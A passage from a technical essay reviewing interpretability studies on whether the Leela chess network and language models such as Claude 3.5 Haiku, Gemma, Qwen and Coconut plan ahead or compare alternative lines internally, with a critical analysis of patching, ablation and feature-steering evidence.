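In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues obtained the two values by making each move on the board and running the network again on the resulting position. The network had not received either of these positions as input when it chose its move, so the values don't show that it had already computed which move led to the better outcome.

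In the original position, the value output gives average probabilities of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the probability of a win rises to 75.6%.

If the policy output compared moves as accurately as the value output evaluates the resulting positions, it would get nearly all of these puzzles right. Leela's tree search does compare these evaluations, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran it with the settings used in training, it gave the most visits to the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles. So, at least on these positions, a single pass through the network does not reproduce the comparison that the search makes using the same network's evaluations.

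Leela could still be making a cruder comparison. To compare two outcomes within a single pass, it would have to compute the resulting positions in some of its layers and evaluate them in the remaining layers. In the separate runs, it can use all 15 layers to evaluate a position already on the board. Leela might therefore compare the outcomes internally but get the comparison wrong, for instance by giving too much weight to the sacrificed piece.

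The choice of puzzles also inflates the 97.0%. In every puzzle, Leela misses the first move but finds the rest, so the win is probably fairly easy to see after that move. The figure doesn't measure how often the two outputs would disagree in ordinary positions.

Another calculation in the study is more informative about what the network has worked out. If the value output simply reflects the moves that Leela is inclined to play, its estimate of the chance of winning should be close to

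Σ p(m) × (chance of winning after move m).

On the forgotten puzzles this average is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it, 12.8 percentage points, comes from the correct move, which has a probability of 16.9% and a 75.7% chance of winning. A player who had compared the moves and found the best one would value the position at about 76%, the same as that move. Even on solved puzzles, Leela's estimate is only 63.0% before the right move, compared with 88.6% after it.

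This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Leela has computed the win and then overridden it. p.b. gave much the same argument when Leela's confidence stayed low on composed problems. If the win is in the activations, it has little effect on the value output. One possible reply is that the value output is also computed from the final layer, where the preference for safety has already taken effect. Applying the logit lens to the value output at layer 13 would help settle this, because a sharp fall in the chance of winning between that layer and the last would support the override.

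### Two correct paths and a decoy

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked directly for an unused alternative. They trained transformers with the design of GPT-3 Small to find paths through graphs of up to 28 points. The input lists the connections in random order, and the model must write a path from point 1 to point 2. Every graph has two correct paths of equal length that share only their start and end points. The model writes one of them, and the other is the unused alternative. Each graph also has at least one decoy path, which starts at point 1 and is just as long but ends somewhere else.

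The researchers then asked how much the model's activations, before it writes anything, reveal about the alternative and about the decoy. They used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is 0 if A and B are independent. Estimating it requires counting how often each pair occurs, which is impossible with raw activations. In the shorter task there are about 590,000 of them per graph. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to compress the activations into one of 256 codes from which it could roughly rebuild them. That network never received the correct paths as a target, so it had no incentive to solve the task itself, as a probe does. The final measure is

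ratio = I(activation code; alternative path) / I(activation code; decoy path).

A ratio above 1 means the activations carry more information about the alternative than about the decoy. The table gives the results for graphs each model solved, along with its accuracy on the task. Some models learned to predict only the next item in the answer, and others the next two.

| Points between start and goal | Training | Ratio | Accuracy |
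|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Next item | 7.60 | 92% |
| 2 | Next two items | 6.29 | 88% |
| 4 | Next two items | 1.82 | 85% |
| 4 | Next item | 1.45 | 60% |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models keep information about correct branches they don't use, and that this information weakens as paths get longer. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers measured the two tasks differently. For short paths they gave each whole path a single code, while for long paths they calculated the information about each point separately and averaged the results. A ratio of 7.60 also doesn't show the amounts involved, since it could come from 0.76 bits against 0.1 or from 0.0076 against 0.001.

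The decoy addresses the simplest objection, that the activations merely store the graph. If they stored all connections equally well, they would carry as much information about the decoy as about the alternative, and the ratio would be about 1.

But a model has good reason to store them unequally. The goal appears in only two connections, each linking it to the last intermediate point of a correct path, and any sensible method of finding a path will prioritise those two points. A model that stored only the goal's neighbours would hold half of the alternative path's intermediate points in the short task and a quarter in the long one, but none of the decoy's. The ratio would then be above 1 and would fall as the paths got longer, as it does, even if the model had never followed the alternative path.

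Another result from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues makes this more plausible. In the short task, the activations carried more information about the model's later state when it chose the second intermediate point than when it chose the first. They compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. The first step back from the goal reaches both correct paths and no decoy.

A fairer decoy would be connected to the goal but break off before reaching the start. If the activations still carried more information about the alternative than about that decoy, the model would probably have traced the alternative all the way to the start. Measuring the same ratio in an untrained network would show how much of it comes from how the graphs are built.

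Even a clear result would leave parallel scoring and search equally likely. The two correct paths are the same length and equally good, so the model can output either one without comparing them.

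## Interventions along one line of play in a chess network

A probe can read a future move from Leela's activations even if the network never uses that information. To test whether Leela uses it, Jenner and colleagues overwrote the activations on particular squares and cut connections between squares, then measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. Their results are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own later moves. It is less clear whether this counts as look-ahead, and the experiments could not have detected a search over alternatives.

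### Choosing the puzzles and altering the boards

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. Many were easy to solve by pattern, so they filtered the puzzles with a second, much weaker network, which has 390,000 adjustable settings to Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if

- the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less,
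- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and
- the weak network gave the opponent's expected reply at least 50%.

The last condition matters because a second good reply could require a different third move. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total.

Each puzzle also needed an altered board for the patching. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds by no more than 0.2. A fall from 50% to 10% is 2.2 in log odds, so each board they kept lowered Leela's log odds at least eleven times as much as the weak network's. From these, they chose the board that changed the weak network's preferences least. The chosen alteration should be one that a simple pattern-matcher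 would not detect.

Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, but an altered board has no real history, so Jenner and colleagues first retrained the network to use only the current position. The retraining did not weaken its play.

### The square where the third move lands

In the full version of the running example, the altered square is h6. Patching does the most damage at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in a late layer. The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern.

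The effects on h6 and g6 are expected. The two boards differ only at h6, so in the earliest layers all the information about the difference is on that square, and Leela computes the knight move's score partly from the final activations on g6. But h4 is an empty square whose only obvious connection to the knight move is that White's rook will land there two moves later.

In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is strict because it picks the most influential of 61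 squares separately for each puzzle, while the solution fixes the third move's square in advance.

Jenner and colleagues had picked boards on which Leela stops choosing the right move, so some damage was inevitable. They discovered that the damage is concentrated on the third move's square. They also found similar results for Leela's estimated chance of winning, so the information on that square affects how Leela evaluates the position as well as which move it picks.

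### Heads that carry information between squares

After layer 12, the first move's landing square matters more than the third's, which suggests that information has moved from the third move's square to the first's. To find how it moved, Jenner and colleagues patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues call this moving information "backward in time". They then set that weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

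For most puzzles, though, cutting this one connection has an effect of less than 1.5. Either the information also travels by other routes, or Leela can often do without it.

A second group of heads seems to compute what a piece could do from a given square. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention weights on random boards and found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute the consequences of the third move. If so, cutting the rook heads' connections out of h4 should stop the network from detecting that a rook there would give check.

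They tested this on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. They zeroed all the attention weights leading out of the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. They spared the connection back to the piece's starting square so that Leela could still process the move itself. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, made little difference.

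This intervention is the most informative. In the running example there is no rook on h4 yet, so tracing a rook's lines from that square would be less useful to a network that evaluates only the present board. But these heads probably also have many simpler uses, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the patching to longer lines and found that its effect depends strongly on which moves share a landing square. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering its landing squares in order of first appearance. The running example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it there, and the rook goes to a new square. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123.

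The effect of patching the player's later move depends on the two moves before it:

| Last three landing squares | What happens | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player follows up elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

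The same order holds for the third and fifth moves. It holds only partly for the seventh, for which Cruz had fewer puzzles and chose them with looser filters. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, which Cruz takes to mean that Leela is near the limit of its look-ahead.

L12H12 follows much the same pattern. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. The head seems to respond to a capture and follow-up whether they come at moves one to three or three to five, which suggests that Leela reuses the same mechanism at different depths. L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in mate, while L12H17, a head in the same layer, matters more in longer puzzles without mate.

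These rules need testing on new puzzles. Cruz formed them by comparing many small groups of puzzles, some with barely 50 members, and reports exceptions. In puzzles of the 12334 type, for example, L12H12 should draw mainly on the fifth move's square under the rules, but it draws on the third's. In three-move puzzles of the 122 and 123 types, patching any single head has little effect, so nobody has identified the route by which the later move influences the first.

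### Why the opponent's reply seems not to matter

Looking ahead in chess requires considering the opponent's reply, but patching the square where the reply lands has little effect. In 83% of Jenner's puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so the effects of the two moves can't be separated. The reply's square is also unimportant in the other 17%, and Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate second or fourth move had a significant direct effect. Cruz could still use probes to decode the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy.

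Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since the filter kept only puzzles in which even the weak network predicts it. Alternatively, omitting the reply from the computation may not make the first move look worse. If Leela's computation omitted the pawn's capture on g6, the knight move would no longer look like a sacrifice, so its log odds might even rise.

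The method could also explain this result, because patching detects only information that differs between the two boards. Black's pawn can take the knight whether the bishop stands on d6 or d2, so swapping activations between those boards doesn't change the information that the capture is possible. Leela could depend heavily on that information without the experiment showing any effect. A better test would alter the board so that the opponent's best reply changes but the player's own moves stay the same.

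The weak effect is therefore poor evidence that Leela ignores the opponent's reply. But because the effect is weak, the experiments show only that Leela uses information connected with the player's own later moves, not that it computes the opponent's reply in between. A network that always predicted the capture of a sacrificed piece could do well on most of these puzzles.

### How far the results depend on the choice of puzzles

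Besides removing easy puzzles, the filters raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% in the original Lichess collection to 83%, because the weak network is especially likely to miss sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also found the largest effects in sacrifices. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result. The published averages therefore describe capture-and-follow-up tactics better than tactics in general.

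Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them to the results of the interventions, so they did not select for puzzles that showed the effect. But they adopted the filter after early experiments on ordinary puzzles had given noisy and often small effects. Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in quiet positions. Some of the filtered puzzles also showed no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team could explain away the ones they had examined, but that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. Jenner guesses that Leela always looks ahead to some extent but often has a rule of thumb that settles the move anyway.

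The effects don't depend on Leela playing the right move, which was one of the filters. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the interventions on their forgotten puzzles, in which Leela drops the right move before its final output. The third move's square again stood out, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again had an effect of more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% it did more damage than zeroing all the head's other weights. These puzzles still had to be difficult for the weak network.

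The results also come mostly from one network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a little evidence from BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, by reporting the same kind of look-ahead in an example position.

### Whether a multi-move pattern would give the same results

p.b.'s objection, that a good enough pattern needs the same information as look-ahead, applies directly to these interventions. If the pattern for the knight move includes the condition that a rook can safely reach h4, damaging the activations on h4 will lower the move's probability without any look-ahead.

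The objection also applies to L12H12. Leela scores the knight move using only the information at e5 and g6, so a pattern-matcher would also need a connection that brings information from h4 to those squares.

Jenner replied that some of the evidence, mainly from the attention heads, suggests that Leela uses the same mechanisms to consider future moves across a broad range of positions. This is a good answer to the idea that Leela has memorised each tactic separately, because separate patterns would not need to pass information through the same head. Cruz's finding that L12H12 functions similarly at different depths strengthens the reply. The piece-movement heads also support it, since checking that a rook can reach h4 does not require tracing where the rook could go next.

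This argument is weaker against the possibility that the network uses a pattern built from general parts. A network could have general mechanisms for working out which squares a rook attacks and which pieces guard them, and combine these into a broad rule about sacrifices that open lines. Cruz's results also give some support to this view, because there is no obvious reason why a general look-ahead procedure would treat a line differently when two moves land on the same square, or use different heads for mates and other wins.

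These interventions make narrow, memorised patterns an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much of a future position Leela works out. None of them tests whether Leela represents the board as it will be after the first moves, with the knight gone and Black's pawn on g6. Experimenters would need to know that to decide between these accounts.

### Why these puzzles cannot reveal search

Even if Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, the experiments cannot show whether it considers more than one line. Every puzzle has a single winning move, and every intervention targets squares on the line that follows it. If Leela also works out what happens after the bishop capture, that computation presumably involves d6 and the squares that come next, but Jenner and colleagues treated those only as "other squares". For a similar reason, they left out puzzles that Leela fails. Leela could have followed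 any of many wrong lines, and without knowing which, they could hardly show that it had looked ahead.

Damaging the information on h4 makes the mate look less likely, so the knight move loses probability. The measurements would be the same whether Leela has worked out only the mating line, has scored that line and the capture separately, or has compared the two.

The choice of altered boards made it even harder to detect a comparison between moves. Jenner and colleagues discarded alterations that made the position much better for the player, because these often lowered the right move's probability by making another move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where the player could take it. That was sensible for studying one line, since they wanted boards on which that line fails. But a comparison should be easiest to detect when the original line still works and another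 move has improved.

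## Interventions where two continuations compete

If a network compares two lines, damaging one should change how it treats the other. Cruz found positions in which Leela splits its probability between two first moves, disturbed each line separately and measured the effect on the other. Researchers have done related experiments with language models, which may have several rhyming words available for the end of a verse, and with Coconut, a method of reasoning without words that its inventors suggested explores many paths at once. Weakening one option often strengthens the other, but this can happen even if the network never compares them.

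### Two good moves in one chess position

Cruz calls the two lines branch A and branch B. Each consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one third move at least 70%.
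- One of the branches is the correct solution. It must not end in checkmate, because Leela seems to handle mates differently.
- The two first moves and the two third moves land on four different squares.
- The weak network from the earlier experiments gives the right first move no more than 5% and the expected reply at least 70%.

These filters cut 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles to 609. Cruz then grouped the puzzles by which moves share a landing square and reported patching results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

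The altered boards had to keep both first moves legal while making Leela give both a much lower probability. Cruz then patched one square at a time. Here, 1A and 3A are the landing squares of the first and third moves in branch A, and 1B and 3B are the corresponding squares in branch B. Patching 3B should mainly damage what Leela has computed about the end of branch B.

In every group, patching 1B strongly raised the log odds of A's first move, and patching 1A did the same for B's. Patching 3B often raised the log odds of A's first move too, as patching 3A did for B's. (Cruz plots the *reduction* in log odds, so a negative value means the move's log odds rose. The formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign.) The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single good line. Cruz notes that Leela still noticeably preferred one of the moves in half to two-thirds of the puzzles, which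 may have further limited the effects.

The results for 1A and 1B are unsurprising, since a move's score depends directly on its landing square. But if damage at 3B lowers the score of B's first move, Leela has used information about where branch B leads, and if damage at 3A does the same for A, it has used information about both branches. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines of play.

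But these are averages over many puzzles. Suppose Leela follows only branch A in half of them and only branch B in the rest. Patching 3A would matter in one half and patching 3B in the other, so the averages would show both effects even though Leela never followed two lines in the same position. Measuring the two effects puzzle by puzzle in Cruz's data could settle this. If both are large in the same puzzle, Leela uses information about both branches at once.

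Requiring the same altered board for both lines may also have affected which puzzles passed. Moving or removing one piece has to spoil both lines, so they probably have something in common, such as relying on the same defender being out of position. Lines that share a weak point are harder to damage separately.

### Why weakening one move strengthens the other

Even if Leela works out both branches in the same puzzle, the rise in A's log odds doesn't show that it compares them. The probabilities have to add up to one, so A gains whenever B loses, as with the knight move and the bishop capture earlier.

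Suppose A and B each have a raw score of 2, and the exponentials of all the other scores add up to 1. Then the log odds of A are

2 − ln(e² + 1) = −0.13.

Now an experimenter damages branch B, which lowers B's score to 1 and changes nothing else. The log odds of A become

2 − ln(e + 1) = 0.69.

| | B intact | B damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of A | 2 | 2 |
| Raw score of B | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of A | 47% | 67% |
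| Probability of B | 47% | 24% |
| Probability of all other moves together | 6% | 9% |
| Log odds of A | −0.13 | 0.69 |

Leela's output has gone from a tie to clearly favoring A, although its computation about A is unchanged. Parallel scoring can therefore produce the pattern that Cruz found.

Cruz's choice of puzzles makes this automatic effect about as large as it can be. When B's score drops slightly, the log odds of A rise by p(B) / (1 − p(A)) times that drop. This fraction is 0.88 in the example, but it would be 0.2 in a puzzle where A has 90% and B has 2%. So the effect of one branch on the other should be easiest to see in evenly balanced positions, whether or not Leela compares the branches.

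The obvious remedy is to measure A's raw score instead of its probability. But raw scores have no fixed zero point, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. It is safer to measure A against a legal move C that belongs to neither branch:

ln(p(A) / p(C)) = z(A) − z(C),

where z is the raw score. Under parallel scoring, damaging B leaves this difference alone. In the table, A is 7.4 times as likely as all the other moves together both before and after the damage, because A and the others have gained by the same factor. If A gains on C when B is damaged, then something about B has affected A's score before the output. The measurement needs only the probabilities that Leela already produces, so it could be made on Cruz's 609 puzzles without finding any new ones.

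A change in this difference would still need checking. The patch at 3B might also affect C, so the average score of several unrelated moves would be a better comparison than C's score alone. A might also depend on the square 3B for reasons unrelated to B, for instance because a piece moved in A passes through that square.

### Whether information crosses between the branches

More direct evidence comes from L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Cruz set its weights to zero one at a time in the two-branch puzzles. The connections from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B mattered, while those between the branches had no significant effect. Cruz describes the head as processing each branch independently.

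This result is what parallel scoring predicts, but it doesn't rule out a comparison elsewhere, since L12H12 is only one of 360 heads. The outcomes of the two branches seem to reach the first-move squares in layer 12, and only two layers follow, so comparing them there would have to be quick. Leela could also compare the branches earlier, on other squares, and use L12H12 only to deliver the results.

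L12H12 behaved differently in a few positions that Cruz built by hand. Cruz wanted puzzles in which Leela's top two first moves both force mate on the third move, but none of the four million Lichess puzzles qualified. In the first handmade position, Leela chose neither mate, though the head still weakly linked the squares of both. After Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, the links became much stronger. The head connected each mating square with the first move that prepares it and also with the first move of the other line.

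Cruz suggests that these crossed links reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler explanation is that the head detects squares where mate is possible and sends that information to any first move that looks like preparation for it, without tracking which mate belongs to which move. The direction of the effect could help distinguish these explanations, because a mate in branch B should make A look better if the head mixes up the lines, but no better, and perhaps worse, if it compares them. The positions are also so unusual that Leela may never have been trained on anything like them, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it does in ordinary games.

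### Rhyming words that a language model prepares

A language model writes one token at a time, but a rhyming couplet requires some thought about how the line will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes such couplets. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". The imitation is imperfect, and gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore checked their conclusions by changing features in the real model.

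In Lindsey and colleagues' main example, the first line of the couplet ends with "grab it", and the model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed to fit. Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could make the line end with "green". These changes worked only at the newline token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word whose feature was added 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

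So the model represents at least two possible endings at once, and the one it selects affects the whole line. This is better evidence than most of the chess results that a model represents alternatives it doesn't use, because the researchers identified both candidates in the same run and switched the model from one to the other.

If suppressing "rabbit" makes the model write "habit", that is much weaker evidence that the model compares the two words than that it represents both. If the words have separate scores and "rabbit" has the higher one, suppressing "rabbit" will leave "habit" with the highest score. The links that Lindsey and colleagues describe run from the rhyming sound to the two words, and from the words to the output, with no link between the words. The same problem arises in chess.

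Feature activations avoid this problem because they don't have to add up to one. If suppressing "rabbit" makes the "habit" features more active in later layers, the candidates affect each other before the output. If the "habit" features stay as they were, parallel scoring is enough to explain the result. Lindsey and colleagues measured features this way in another experiment, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but left the features for naming a capital city largely unaffected.

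A branch, as defined here, includes the continuation, but at the newline token the model has only two possible last words. It might choose "rabbit" because rabbits go with carrots, then find a way to reach that word as it writes. The results from adding other words support this explanation. In a poem whose first line ends in "light", the model still ended the next line with "green" when the researchers added the feature for that word. The lack of a rhyme would have been a good reason for a process that evaluated endings after the newline to reject "green".

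### Other models given the same kind of task

A model can write an acceptable rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted the model as planning only if a feature for a later word was active in advance, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later word. No group of features met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues about the sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word.

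The same researchers found some planning when Gemma wrote computer programs. In one task, Gemma calculated tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, using the standard formula containing n + 2. When the researchers suppressed an early feature for that "2", the model abandoned the formula and wrote a faulty function that calls itself. They didn't show that this second program was present in the activations before the suppression, so the model may have come up with it only after losing the formula, even though the result looks like a switch to a second plan.

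Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required a planned word to cause the model both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that make room for it (*backward planning*).

In one task the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". Representing the upcoming word, "accountant", before the article helps the model choose "an". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest two always answered "a". Features for the planned word were active before the article, and switching them off made the models worse at choosing "an". Making them five times as strong improved results on cases the models had got wrong. Neither change did much when the right article was "a", presumably because the models choose it by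 default.

This experiment is good evidence that the models use a future word to choose the present one, but it concerns only one planned word. A bookkeeper also handles financial records, and "bookkeeper" takes "a" rather than "an". Researchers could strengthen the features for "bookkeeper" and measure the effect on those for "accountant". This would test whether the two words compete in a task where researchers already know which features matter.

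Hanna and Ameisen then tested couplets with 985 first lines, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its ordinary rhyming accuracy of about 60%, so it does have forward planning. The line leading up to the rhyme also changed. The researchers then removed the last word and had the model complete the line again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The changed line was no more likely than the original to produce that rhyme, so the model had changed its wording without preparing the new ending.

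On their account, the Qwen models write most of the second line with little planning, detect that it is nearly over, and then retrieve the sound they need from the first line. They carry forward a sound, such as "-ayed", which fits many words, so there are no competing words to compare at that stage. In a small minority of couplets, however, the largest model had features for a particular last word before writing it, mostly in short phrases such as "in the night".

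Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where a model stores the coming rhyme. They used 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline token in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then took five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", copied activations from one line to the other, and generated 20 completions for each pair.

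Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of what it stored at the newline. Copying the newline's activations at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other models, the same change had almost no effect, but copying the activations of the last word usually worked well. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Swapping only the information passing through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of completions.

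These results are consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, since the Qwen models in both studies get the rhyme by attending back to the first line. Gemma-3-27B is more like Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study also shows why probe results need caution, since the rhyme could be decoded at the newline in models that didn't use it there.

The patching experiment on Gemma provides little evidence about alternatives. After the patch, the model has the sound of "fear" stored at the newline and the word "fright" still in its prompt, so two rhymes compete, but only because the experimenters created the conflict. The result shows which source the model relies on when it writes the last word, and Gemma could do this without weighing one ending against the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only model in these studies for which there is good evidence of rival endings that it generated itself, and nobody has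 shown that it compares them.

### Coconut and the claim of breadth-first search

Rhymes involve a choice between endings, while Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is supposed to handle several paths at once. A language model that reasons in writing turns its final activations into a word at each step and takes that word as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the activations back in directly, as a vector called a *latent thought*. During training, latent thoughts replace the written steps of a solution stage by stage.

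Because a vector might represent several things at once, while a written step has to name one, Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut performs something like a *breadth-first search*, which examines every point one link away from the start, then every point two links away, and so on. They tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. For example, given that every dax is both a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A breadth-first search would look at wug and zug together, then follow the links from both.

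The Coconut evidence came from stopping the model after a few thoughts and making it continue in words. The probabilities of the possible next words were spread over several points at first, then became concentrated on those that led to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, object that the model was trained to produce such mixtures of thoughts and words, so its ability to do so is unsurprising. The case study doesn't show that Coconut needs this process to solve the puzzle. In their own tests, Coconut settled on its final answer early.

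Even if a network really does explore paths breadth-first, it might just be scoring them in parallel. This would count as search in the strict sense only if what the network found on one path affected how it handled the others, for example if it dropped the other paths once one reached the target.

### Taking the thoughts away

Three studies tested whether the thoughts matter. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) removed them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also ran models without thoughts, and in a further test added random noise more than a hundred times as large as a typical thought, just before the model answered. The table gives some of the results on ProsQA. "Fine-tuned" means the model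 had already learned ordinary language before its Coconut training.

| Study | Network | Change to the thoughts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Removed | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Removed | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Noise added | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Noise added | 99.4% | 99.4% |
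| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two layers, trained from scratch | Removed | 94.5% | 13.8% |

The fine-tuned models hardly need their thoughts to solve these puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts through the model's output stage and found that the final answer dominated from the beginning. By contrast, a model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next step at first and the answer only at the end. They conclude that fine-tuned Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

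In the small networks trained from scratch, by contrast, intermediate thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next point but kept a good deal on its wrong neighbours. The width of the thought vector also mattered. With total network size held constant, a wide two-layer version averaged 96.0% with its thoughts and 30.9% without them over three training runs, while a narrow 12-layer version averaged 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. We would expect this if holding several points at once takes up room in the vector.

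These networks are the best evidence that Coconut can hold alternatives, but the evidence has two weaknesses. One is that the networks were trained to output the first point on the path after one thought, the second after two thoughts, and so on. Removing all the thoughts may therefore make a network output the wrong point, even if it has computed the answer. That would explain how accuracy could fall to 13.8% when guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The same training could also explain the probability on wrong neighbours. A network that can't determine which point comes next should spread its prediction over the possibilities, and it can do so without following any of them further.

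### Whether the pattern requires a search

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the breadth-first pattern depends on feeding thoughts back into the model. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so that no thought could build on the one before. As in Coconut, the probability on the points that lead to the answer grew. A variant of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training rather than the feedback.

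This undermines the original argument, though it doesn't rule out exploration. A transformer can follow several paths through its layers without feedback, so the control model could be doing that too. The stronger evidence is that removing the learned tokens left the control's accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.6% compared with 95.4%.

Cui and colleagues tested the breadth-first claim on school arithmetic problems, where Coconut does depend on its thoughts; noise reduced the accuracy of their GPT-2 version from 34.1% to 3.8%. The model had tended to forget how to switch to words partway through, so they first changed the training to let it do so. They then let it have one to five thoughts, sampled 100 completions in words, and counted the different next steps. For comparison, they did the same after one to five written steps.

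| Steps before the random continuations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps after thoughts | 18.8 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Different next steps after written steps | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Right answer appears at least once, thoughts | 82% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 69% |
| Right answer appears at least once, written steps | 62% | 55% | 48% | 46% | 44% |
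| Most common answer is right, thoughts | 44% | 42% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Most common answer is right, written steps | 44% | 44% | 43% | 44% | 44% |

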